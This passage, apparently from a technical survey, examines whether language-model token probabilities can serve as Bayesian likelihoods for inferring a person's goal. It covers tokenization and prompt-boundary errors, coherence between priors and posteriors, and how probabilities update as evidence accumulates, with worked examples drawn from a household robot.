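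Length and tokenization affect the posterior only if their effects on the score differ between hypotheses. Suppose a conversation scores −200 nats under a baking goal and −206 under a tea goal, and both scores are 0.5% too low. The corrected scores are −199.00 and −204.97, so the difference changes from 6 to 5.97 nats. But if the error were 0.5% under baking and 1% under tea, the corrected difference would be 4.94 nats, and the original odds for baking would be too high by a factor of 2.9. The errors probably mostly cancel, because they depend mostly on the words, which are the same under both goals. But none of the studies compared the error for one string after two different prompts.

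Geh and colleagues found even smaller gaps in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mamba, models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. On strings from a set of science questions, their estimate of the full sum was never meaningfully above the canonical probability. They also found exceptions. Gemma's canonical tokenization of "tongueless" is "tong", "uel" and "ess", which has 47% of the string's probability, while the more natural "tongue" and "less" has 52%. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenization had only 0.04%, so the word's score was 7.8 nats too low. A household robot could encounter such words as brand or pet names, so it would be safest to check whether they change the ratio.

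In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2025), Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues found a much larger gap when they scored 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text with four newer models of up to 14 billion parameters. Including other tokenizations lowered the average number of bits per byte by 16% to 19%, which would change a score of −200 nats by more than 30 nats. They explain the gain partly by non-canonical tokenizations that are more probable than the canonical one. Almost the whole gain appeared when their program kept only two candidate tokenizations at a time, so it can't come mainly from adding up many improbable ones. But Geh and colleagues usually found the canonical tokenization to be the most probable, at least in short texts. The 4,000 bytes are a small sample, and the conflict remains unexplained. A designer can't assume that the 0.5% figure applies to a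 new model and should measure the gap on the kind of text the system will score.

The estimates may also be too low. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) compared importance sampling with a simpler method in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*. The simpler method lists the tokenizations that differ from the canonical one by splitting a single token in two, adds random ones that are not too long, and has the model score each of them once. Because all these sequences are different, their total probability can't exceed the true sum over non-canonical tokenizations. Importance sampling gave a figure below this total, and therefore certainly too low, in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and task. Their importance sampler chose token by token rather than word by word, so the result doesn't directly refute the estimates of Chirkova and colleagues.

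Pohl and colleagues also used the non-canonical tokenizations alone to answer multiple-choice questions. On a science test, the largest Gemma 3 model they tested scored 93.4% with canonical probabilities, 81.1% with their estimate of the non-canonical part, and 52.8% with an importance sampling estimate of the same part. The non-canonical part therefore contains information about the answer, but a poor estimate can lose most of it. Adding such an estimate to a likelihood is safe when the estimate is small compared with the canonical term, but risky for unusual words, where a correction would matter most.

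### Adding the missing probability or removing it

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, propose the opposite correction. Because a tokenizer prepared the training text, the model has never seen a non-canonical sequence, and they regard any probability on such sequences as a mistake. If a system scores only canonical sequences, the probabilities of all strings can add up to less than one. Their global method divides each canonical probability by the total, Z:

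P(string | h) = P(canonical tokenization | h) / Z(h)

Z is the probability that a text written by the model is canonical throughout. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the correction saved about 1.4 bits per text, so Z was roughly 2^(−1.4), or 38%. More than half the texts this model writes would therefore contain at least one non-canonical split. This is compatible with the high canonical shares that Geh and colleagues found, because a long text has many places where an unusual split can occur. They also found that most of the non-canonical texts were not in English and that many were computer code.

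Dividing by Z doesn't change the ratios between strings after the same prompt. But Bayesian inference compares the same string after different prompts, and Z may differ between them. If 99% of the model's requests after the baking prompt are canonical, and 97% after the tea prompt, the correction changes the odds by 2%. For short English requests, Z should be close to 1 under any goal, so it hardly matters whether the missing probability is added or removed. It could matter more if one hypothesis made the model expect code or another language.

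Computing Z exactly would require summing over endless possible texts, so the same paper also describes a local method that needs less computation. At each step, it removes every token that would make the sequence non-canonical and rescales the rest. This guarantees canonical texts but distorts their relative probabilities, because a text gains more if it passes through points where the model had put a lot of probability on forbidden tokens. The local method still predicted Wikipedia text better than the global one for five of the six models, although the global method predicted newspaper text better for all six. The size of the local correction varies with both the words and the prompt, so its effect on likelihood ratios needs testing before anyone relies on them.

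### Where the prompt ends

A much larger error can arise where the prompt ends and the scored text begins. Vieira and LeBrun's paper on character-level models gives an example with GPT-2. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the model gives " one" a probability of 0.98 and goes on to complete the proverb about the one-eyed man. If the prompt ends with a space, the probability of "one" falls to 0.0000005, a drop of 14.5 nats in log probability, and the most probable continuation starts "ills of the world".

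This happens because GPT-2's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word after it, so " one" is a single token. A space at the end of the prompt becomes a separate token. In the training text, a separate space token hardly ever came before an ordinary word, since the tokenizer would have merged the two, so the model has learned to predict something unusual after it. Researchers call this the prompt boundary problem, and it can occur wherever a prompt ends inside what would naturally be one token.

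Probability theory requires that if two continuations begin with the same text, moving that text into the prompt leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The probability ratio of " one" to " ills" after the original prompt should equal the ratio of "one" to "ills" after the space is moved into the prompt. In the example, moving the space changes which word is more probable.

This problem often arises in multiple-choice tests after the word "Answer:". According to Sood and Savelka, a 2025 study by Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense found that whether the tokenizer joined the space to the answer letter or to the text before it could change accuracy by up to 11% and could also change the ranking of models.

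In the robot's case, if the baking prompt ended with a space and the tea prompt did not, an error of 14.5 nats would change the likelihood ratio by a factor of about 2 million. If both prompts end with a space, much of the error should cancel, but the ratio for the first word then depends on two tiny probabilities in a context that is rare in the training data. Putting the space at the start of the scored request avoids this mistake. More generally, a designer can tokenize the prompt and the request together and check that a token ends exactly where the prompt does.

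A common fix, called token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to begin with the removed characters. With the proverb, it removes the lone space, so the model can choose " one" again. But removing one token is not always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Healing removes the "l", but the most probable token after " wor" that begins with "l" is "l" itself, so the model continues with the misspelling "worlwide". It can't choose the natural token " world" because " wor" is still in the prompt.

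The full solution is to convert the token-level model into a character-level one. Vieira and colleagues sum over every token sequence that spells the prompt, including sequences whose last token runs past its end. They call this set the covering of the prompt. For "Hello, worl" it has 36,608 members, and the one ending in " world" holds 98% of the probability. The probability of the next character is a ratio of two such sums:

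P("d" | "Hello, worl") = P(covering of "Hello, world") / P(covering of "Hello, worl")

The same formula works for a whole request. The system divides the total probability of the prompt and request together by the total probability of the prompt alone. These totals include the non-canonical tokenizations, so the result no longer depends on where a token ends.

The covering also handles speech that breaks off mid-word. If a door slams and the robot hears only "Can you pass the flo", scoring the canonical tokens of "flo" would measure how often people say that fragment and then continue from it with a new token. The covering includes " flour" and " flowers" as whole tokens, so the score accounts for every way the person might have continued.

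Computing the sum exactly can take exponentially long, so Vieira and colleagues keep only the most probable groups of sequences as they move through the text. Keeping eight groups gave nearly the same next-character probabilities as keeping 128. With eight groups, their program processed about 27 bytes per second using Llama 3.1 8B on one graphics processor. At that speed, scoring an 80-character request would take about 3 seconds per goal. This is slow for a kitchen robot considering twenty possible goals, but fast enough to check offline whether the ordinary scores give the same ratios when the prompt ends in the right place.

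## Do a model's priors, likelihoods and posteriors fit together?

In systems like CLIPS and BIP-ALM, the language model supplies likelihoods and ordinary code computes the posterior. A designer could also get the posterior directly from the model by putting the person's request in the prompt and scoring each possible goal as a continuation. If the model's probabilities were consistent with each other, both methods would give the same answer. Often they don't, and the mismatch shows that some of the probabilities are wrong, even when nobody knows what the person wanted.

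### Two orders, two joint distributions

A language model defines a single probability distribution over strings, and the chain rule keeps it consistent about any one string. But a goal and a request form different strings depending on which comes first. "She wanted to bake a cake. She asked for flour" is one string, and "She asked for flour. She wanted to bake a cake" is another. The prior and the likelihood come from prompts that put the goal first, while the posterior comes from a prompt that puts the request first. Probability theory requires

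P(h) × P(e | h) = P(e) × P(h | e)

because both sides are the probability that the person has goal h and makes request e. In a language model, each side is the probability of a different string, and neither the design nor the training forces them to be equal.

Suppose the only goals are baking and tea, the only requests are for flour and milk, and a model gives these probabilities:

| Goal and request | Goal first: P(h) × P(e given h) | Request first: P(e) × P(h given e) |
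|---|---|---|
| Baking, flour | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Baking, milk | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Tea, flour | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Tea, milk | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each column is a proper probability distribution, but after a request for flour, the goal-first column gives baking a probability of 0.30 / 0.34 = 88% and the request-first column gives it 70%. The likelihood ratio for flour is 5 in one column and about 2.4 in the other.

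Even a model that fitted its training text perfectly could produce such a table. A writer who reports a request for flour before giving the goal may do so because the goal is a surprise, such as making glue. The mismatch still means that the two columns can't both be right about the person in the kitchen.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured this mismatch in base models. In one item about novelists, the prior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". The likelihood is the probability of "social observers" after a prompt that names Austen as the favourite author and continues with "I prefer reading". The posterior is the probability of the author's name when the sentence about social observers comes first.

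They then compare two authors, c₁ and c₂, given a piece of evidence x. The expected update is the log likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in log-odds from prior to posterior:

expected = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over all comparisons. Comparing two authors at a time cancels P(x). In the kitchen example, a request for flour has an expected update of log 5 = 1.61 nats towards baking, but the observed update is only 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44 nats.

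GPT-4o wrote the items for ten categories, each with at least five candidates, twenty pieces of evidence and three opening remarks. It was instructed to give all the candidates in a category names with the same number of tokens, so that length would not favour any of them. The items produced 6,460 comparisons. These overlap, since five authors form ten pairs but only four of the ten log ratios are independent, so the data contain less information than 6,460 independent comparisons would.

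For the larger model that the paper lists from each of five families, the results were:

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Updates in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 67.9% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 75.8% |

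The slope comes from the best-fitting line through observed updates plotted against expected updates. A model that obeyed Bayes' rule exactly would have a correlation of 1 and a slope of 1. The smaller models in the same families had correlations between 0.48 and 0.67, and across all the models the correlation closely followed the logarithm of the number of parameters, rising as it rose. The correlation also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. It is less clear whether it rises as a single model trains for longer, because that upward trend was not statistically significant.

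### What the correlation hides

The correlation of 0.74 is fairly high, but correlation ignores scale, as in the tests of CLIPS and NIPE. Posteriors that always moved by a tenth of the expected amount would still give a correlation of 1. If the slope is 0.48, evidence of 2 nats for baking would shift the direct posterior by only 0.96 nats, from even odds to 72% instead of 88%. Even in the best model, about a quarter of the updates went in the wrong direction, although in some of these cases the evidence must have favoured neither candidate and both updates must have been close to zero.

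Imran and colleagues had a good reason to prefer a correlation to the average squared difference between expected and observed updates. They tried both, and found that a model can bring the squared difference to zero by giving every token the same probability. All its likelihood ratios are then 1 and its posteriors equal its priors, so the expected and observed updates match exactly. This kind of coherence is useless to a robot, so a fair test needs both the correlation and the slope.

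A slope below 1 looks like under-updating, as though the model reacted too weakly to evidence. But errors in the measured likelihood ratios can flatten the slope on their own. Suppose a model's posteriors always move by exactly the true log likelihood ratio, which varies between items with a standard deviation of 2 nats. Suppose also that the likelihood prompts add a wording error to each measured ratio, again with a standard deviation of 2 nats. Many of the most extreme measured ratios are then extreme because of the error, which the posteriors don't share. The slope comes out at

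variance of true ratios / (variance of true ratios + variance of errors) = 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5

although the updating is perfect. Statisticians call this regression dilution.

Based on the published figures, noise in the likelihoods could account for most of the flattening, but not all of it. If all the scatter came from independent errors in the likelihood ratios, the corrected slope would be the measured slope divided by the square of the correlation. That gives 0.87 for Qwen 2.5, and between 0.74 and 0.93 across the five models in the table. If the scatter comes from the priors and posteriors instead, the slopes need no correction and the under-updating is real.

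Imran and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they found that the slope was lower for less probable evidence. This fits the noise explanation, because errors in individual tokens can add up more in long or unusual texts. Noise would be the more worrying explanation for a system that takes its likelihoods from the model, since the errors would be in the numbers it uses.

The study covers only base models, none of them large by current standards. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) has since applied the same coefficient to the internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games. The slope fell in later rounds, but it was close to 1 in the early ones, so a low slope is not inevitable.

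### A conflicting result

An earlier study found no clear gain in Bayesian consistency from a stronger model. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast pairs of related events, such as the Republican Party winning the 2024 US presidential election and winning the popular vote. For each of 51 pairs, the models reasoned briefly and wrote out four probabilities: P(A), P(B), P(A | B) and P(B | A). The size of a violation is

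√|P(A | B) × P(B) − P(B | A) × P(A)|

and anything above 0.2 counts as strong. The threshold is stricter than it looks, because of the square root. In the kitchen table, the two values for baking and flour, 0.30 and 0.21, give a violation of √0.09 = 0.3.

GPT-3.5 had strong violations in 68.6% of the pairs and GPT-4 in 58.8%. With more random sampling, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, at 74.5% compared with 64.7%. GPT-4 did much better on the simpler checks. For example, the rate of strong violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to one was 52.6% for GPT-3.5 and 10.9% for GPT-4.

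According to Imran and colleagues, the lack of progress had been attributed to the "reversal curse", the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". They object that the curse should then have spoiled their own results too. Their own explanation is that a measure based on errors penalises confident models. By this measure, a model that gives more extreme answers can violate Bayes' rule, while one that answered 50% to everything never would.

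That can't be the whole explanation, because the negation and paraphrase checks also measure errors, a model that always answered 50% would pass them too, and GPT-4 improved on both. The small sample may matter more. The gap between 68.6% and 58.8% is five of 51 pairs, and its direction depends on the sampling setting. The studies also differ in almost everything else. Fluri and colleagues tested two chat models that wrote forecasts after reasoning, while Imran and colleagues read token probabilities from base models. The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither shows how coherent a chat model's token probabilities would be.

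### When the incoherent posterior is the better one

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tested whether coherence helps. They had models take in evidence in several ways and measured how far each resulting posterior was from the one Bayes' rule requires, which they call the information processing gap. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), Chen and colleagues used the product of the model's own priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses as the reference, and measured the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the request for flour, where Bayes' rule gives 88% and the direct answer is 70%, this divergence is about 0.1 nats.

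The models made nearly Bayesian updates for some ways of presenting the evidence, but for others they seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. This rule of thumb often did better than exact Bayesian calculation on tasks that depended on the posterior. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. Applying Bayes' rule correctly doesn't fix errors in the prior or the likelihood.

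Suppose the true likelihood ratio for a request is 3, so the correct posterior from even odds is 75%, but the model's likelihoods give a ratio of 50. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 98%. If the model is asked directly and answers 80%, its answer is incoherent with its own likelihoods but much closer to the correct posterior. Judged by the coefficient, this model would also appear to under-update. A low coefficient can therefore mean that the posteriors move too little or that the likelihood ratios are too extreme. A designer choosing between calculating the posterior and asking the model for it needs real outcomes to test both methods against.

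### One text, predicted in different orders

Putting the goal before or after the request changes the text itself. A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes only the order in which a model predicts its tokens. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that under a true probability distribution the order makes no difference. For a text of two tokens,

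P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂)

and in longer texts each factor is a ratio of two joint probabilities, so that everything cancels except the probability of the whole text. This holds for predicting forwards, backwards or in any fixed scrambled order.

To test whether models meet this requirement, they trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on twenty years of neuroscience papers. The versions covered three model sizes, from 124 to 774 million parameters, and three text orders (forward, backward and scrambled), with three random starting points for each combination. They compared the models by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

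Across 9,413 texts, the perplexities of forward and backward models correlated at 0.995, but the forward models were consistently better. Their lead grew with model size, from 0.19 to 0.67 standard deviations of the difference between the two. Models trained on scrambled text were far worse than both. The correlation again makes the agreement look closer than it is, since a gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

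Luo and colleagues trace the differences to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Forward and backward models both give extra weight to the nearest and farthest tokens, while scrambled models have a different pattern. Several earlier studies also found that order matters, but Luo and colleagues show that those studies inadvertently compared different texts. For example, some left out the token that marks the beginning of a text, and others built a new tokenizer for the reversed text.

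These disagreements can only be model errors, since the text is identical. They arise between separately trained models, each of which is coherent by itself. The experiment therefore shows that architecture and training affect sequence probabilities, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute to the mismatch in a goal-first and request-first comparison.

### Probabilities that a model writes out

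A different line of research tests verbalized probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as a day in England being rainy and being cold. They combined the answers into sums that must equal zero, for example

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's do. They were near zero with equal numbers of positive and negative terms, too high with one extra positive term, and higher still with two. The larger model in each family deviated less, but no model was fully coherent.

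Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler, originally a theory of human judgement. It assumes that a coherent probability θ lies underneath, that the judge draws N imaginary samples from it, and that a prior of strength β then pulls the estimate towards one half:

average judgement = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 10 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three terms become 0.33, 0.25 and 0.50, so the sum is 0.08 instead of zero. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts each sample, fits the answers about equally well. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler on theoretical rather than empirical grounds, because it resembles accounts of next-word prediction as implicit Bayesian inference.

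A pull towards one half would especially distort likelihoods, because they are often small. In the earlier example of requests that mention flour, the true rates of 30% and 2% gave a ratio of 15. With the same N and β, the judgements would be 33% and 10%, and the ratio would fall to 3.3.

Newer models are much more coherent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability:

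P(X) = Σ_z P(z) × P(X | z)

The same sum gives the denominator of Bayes' rule, with the hypotheses in place of z. In a typical item, X is a claim and z is whether a news source is careful or careless, which the model has to infer from the source's record. Each probability came from a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The direct answer and the sum differed by an average of 0.08 log-odds for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, 0.37.

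Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate inconsistency that changes with the wording from inconsistency that persists. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. Most of GLM's gap came from wording, so averaging over several prompts should reduce it, but Gemini's persisted across wordings. In all seven models, the noise from rewording was larger than the persistent inconsistency.

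A large gap was also a useful warning sign. When the gap exceeded 0.5 log-odds, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was below 0.1. Some of this is inevitable, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Gemini's direct answers were usually further off than its sums, but for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the sums were usually further off.

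Filbry and colleagues found far fewer violations when the model gave all its answers in one conversation, so asking the questions in separate conversations may make models look less coherent than they can be. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the order of the questions also matters. In that study, the models' posteriors were close to those implied by their own stated priors and likelihoods, but GPT-4o's tended to fall short.

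None of this carries over directly to token probabilities. A model can work out a number and check it against the rules of probability before writing it down, but it makes no such check on the probability it assigns to "Could you hand me the big bowl?" after a description of baking.

### Must a language model be coherent?

Calling these mismatches failures assumes that a language model ought to be coherent, which philosophers dispute. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, from being arational, like a toaster, to which no norms of rationality apply.

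They argue that base models are arational, meaning that norms of coherence don't apply to them. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state of a base model is defective only if it makes the model predict text badly. People's writing is also full of contradictions, which a model that learned it faithfully should reproduce. If training rewards truthful answers, the internal states become subject to a standard of truth, and the norms of coherence then apply.

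The last step relies on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. For any incoherent set of credences, or degrees of belief, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Suppose someone gives both a statement and its negation a credence of 0.6. One of the two is true, so the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 in each would give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, whichever one is true.

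To apply this to a language model, Hofweber and colleagues need a credence for each statement. They ask the model whether p is the case and compare the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing and disagreeing:

credence in p = P(agree) / [P(agree) + P(disagree)]

If the model agrees with probability 0.4, disagrees with probability 0.1, and otherwise avoids the question, its credence in p is 0.8. The definition doesn't require the credences in p and its negation to add up to one, so researchers can test whether they do.

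Hofweber and colleagues stop short of requiring models to update by Bayes' rule, because they see no clear sense yet in which a language model receives evidence. They also concede that inconsistent answers in such tests are hard to interpret, because most models are trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness. An inconsistent answer could be a failure of rationality or a sign that the model learned the text well.

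Others reject parts of this view. Filbry and colleagues cite the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argues that language models can never be ideally rational because of how they sample the probabilities they state. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats coherence and whether stated beliefs guide an agent's actions as separate questions, and notes that an agent can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully coherent. Imran and colleagues treat the token probabilities of base models as credences, which Hofweber and colleagues would not. Imran and colleagues admit, however, that it is unclear whether these probabilities reflect beliefs that a model would act on.

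A robot's designer doesn't have to settle the dispute. Norms of rationality don't apply to thermometers, but if two in the same oven differ by 20 degrees, at least one is wrong. A base model that gives 88% by one route and 70% by the other may be describing two kinds of text correctly and breaking no norm, but the person in the kitchen has only one goal, and the robot can't act on both numbers.

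## Do the probabilities move correctly as evidence accumulates?

A household robot updates its beliefs after each of the many requests it hears in a morning, so an error that hardly matters in one update can grow. Probability theory sets two conditions on how beliefs should change over a series of observations.

### Order and drift

The first condition, exchangeability, applies when the order of the observations carries no information, as with repeated flips of one coin. Any two sequences with the same number of heads must then have the same probability. Suppose an observer starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the observer's probability of heads on the next flip is

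P(heads next) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

The sequence heads, heads, tails has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails, heads, heads has the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

The second condition, the martingale property, is that the expected future belief equals the present belief, since an observer who expects the next observation to raise a probability should have raised it already. After one head, the observer gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, so its expected value after the next toss is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

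The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a model's predictions for an endless series of coin flips are exchangeable, the model predicts exactly as if it had a prior over the coin's bias and updated it by Bayes' rule. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a predictor that starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new result always has an expected change of zero, yet it gives heads 0.495 after a head and then a tail, and 0.505 after a tail and then a head. A predictor that fails a martingale test therefore cannot be Bayesian about exchangeable data, but one that passes may not be Bayesian either.

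Coin flips and patient records fit these conditions better than conversation does. "And the sugar too, please" makes sense only after an earlier request, so a robot should not expect a person's sentences to be exchangeable.

### Invented patients and repeated answers

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, introduced the martingale test for language models. In their example, a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, and the company uses a language model to generate the rest. The generated results add no information about the drug, so on average they shouldn't change the model's prediction for any patient. Falck and colleagues call such a change an introspective hallucination.

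In the main experiment, each model received a prompt containing 50 coin flips and continued the series many times. The researchers then compared statistics of the continuations with the range expected from a Bayesian observer. Most models stayed within the range when the continuations had 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more models fell outside it when the continuations had 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test with numbers drawn from a normal distribution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed with short texts about a symptom and a disease.

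Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. They are right that the inference is not exact, but long continuations are a severe test because, as they point out, a small chance of going wrong at each step adds up. A 1% chance per flip becomes a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 flips. A robot gets its evidence from a person, so its errors don't compound through evidence it invented.

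In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions, where they could read the probability of each answer letter directly. They had Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (7 billion) answer the same question repeatedly, with the earlier answers left in the text. The average probability of each option drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

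Putting a few independently drawn answers, called seed answers, in the prompt reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones. But steadier probabilities were not always better calibrated. On a test of common-sense questions, five seed answers raised the untuned Llama model's accuracy from 50% to 78%, which only matched its accuracy when asked once, and raised its expected calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197. Fine-tuning and seed answers together lowered the error to 0.067, compared with 0.107 for asking once.

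### What the order of the evidence costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order changes a model's probabilities and ask how much worse this makes its predictions. They measure the extra log loss, which is how much less log probability a model gives to the next observation, on average, than a Bayesian predictor would. They prove that

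average extra loss of a single order = extra loss of the averaged prediction + order-averaging gain

Averaging the model's probabilities over all orders of the evidence never gives a higher log loss than using a single order does on average. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and a model gives 0.7 when the evidence comes in one order and 0.5 in the other. The average is 0.6, so it has no extra loss, while using either order alone adds about 0.02 nats of loss per prediction.

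On coin-like data, the extra loss after 256 observations was small, at 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one. Almost any sensible method does well with that much data, so results from short series are more informative. After four observations, the smaller model's averaged prediction was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian prediction and much further from the raw frequencies. Raw frequencies are a poor guide in series this short, since four heads in a row would put the probability of tails at zero.

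Chlon and colleagues attribute order sensitivity to positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in the text. Small models they trained without it made the same prediction regardless of order. But language models need this signal for tasks that depend on order. When they reset the positions of the examples in Qwen2.5, the effect of order on coin data fell by a factor of about 21, but the loss rose more than fivefold on a task where the first example mattered.

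"In expectation" means averaged over orders, but a robot normally scores a request after seeing the evidence in one order. The error from using a single order can be larger in ordinary text. When models answered questions from 3 to 60 passages, averaging over the order of the passages reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.0098 for Llama 3.1 8B. For small fluctuations, this reduction is about half the variance of the log probability, so a token's log probability would typically shift by about 0.46 nats for Qwen and 0.14 for Llama. Over a whole request, shifts like Qwen's could be as large as the robot's 2-nat preference for baking, unless they were much the same under both goals.

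### Coins with a known bias

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, used coin flips to separate a model's starting probabilities from how it updates them. They gave each model 50 prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They then rescaled the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to add up to one, and found that every model favoured heads.

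When the prompt stated the coin's bias, for example that it lands on heads 20% of the time, the base models mostly ignored this and gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated bias was 0% or 100%.

This is a serious problem for likelihoods, because an inference system also states a hypothesis in the prompt and scores the evidence after it. If a coin lands on heads 80% of the time under one hypothesis and 20% under the other, a head should favour the first by 4 to 1. A model that assigns heads a probability of about 70% under both gives a likelihood ratio near 1, like the model that ignored the goal in the flour example.

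Showing the models actual coin flips brought their probabilities closer to the true bias than describing the bias did. Three flips in the prompt helped a lot, but even after 100 the probabilities did not fully match the bias. Among Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models were not clearly better.

To study the updates, Gupta and colleagues used a series in which the chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% after 50 flips. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit the models' probabilities well, but a version that gradually discounts old flips did. It keeps a count a for heads and b for tails. At each flip it multiplies both counts by γ, adds 1 to the count for the side that came up, and predicts heads with probability a / (a + b). With γ = 1, nothing is discounted. With a lower γ, the total weight of all past flips levels off at 1 / (1 − γ):

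| Model | γ, base model | Weight in flips | γ, instruction-tuned | Weight in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviations from Bayes' rule to poor priors rather than faulty updates. This seems to understate the faulty updating at the lower values of γ. After ten heads and then one tail, an observer who starts with a = b = 1 and discounts nothing gives heads a probability of 85% on the next toss. With the Llama base model's γ, the probability is 82%, but with the instruction-tuned version's it is only 47%, because that γ discounts most of the evidence from the ten heads.

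Discounting earlier flips is reasonable for a coin that may change, as this one did, so the fitted values may overstate how much the models forget about a steady coin. The martingale test would not detect discounting in either case, because the expected change in a / (a + b) is zero for every γ, even though the order of the flips matters whenever γ is below 1.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 flips, one per turn, to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and measured the token probabilities of two answer options after each flip. The probabilities usually moved in the right direction, but they often stayed too close to 0.5 in smaller models and often went too far towards 0 or 1 in larger ones.

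The overshoot may come partly from the prompt, which tells the model to predict the next flip. As in Wagner and Abend's coin example, a model that guesses optimally should give the more common side a probability near 1. Some smaller models also behaved visibly differently when they received the same flips in a single prompt.

In another of their tasks, models had to identify which of four types of viewer had rated a series of films, then predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but did not reliably predict the rating better. A model may therefore be good at choosing among hypotheses but poor at giving the probability of evidence under each one.

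### Bets that always lose

Filbry and colleagues began with an older test of coherence, which checks whether probabilities allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In a separate chat, it gave an 88% chance that China would not. At these prices, someone who bought a ticket on each outcome, with each ticket paying $1 if correct, would spend $1.23 and get back exactly $1.

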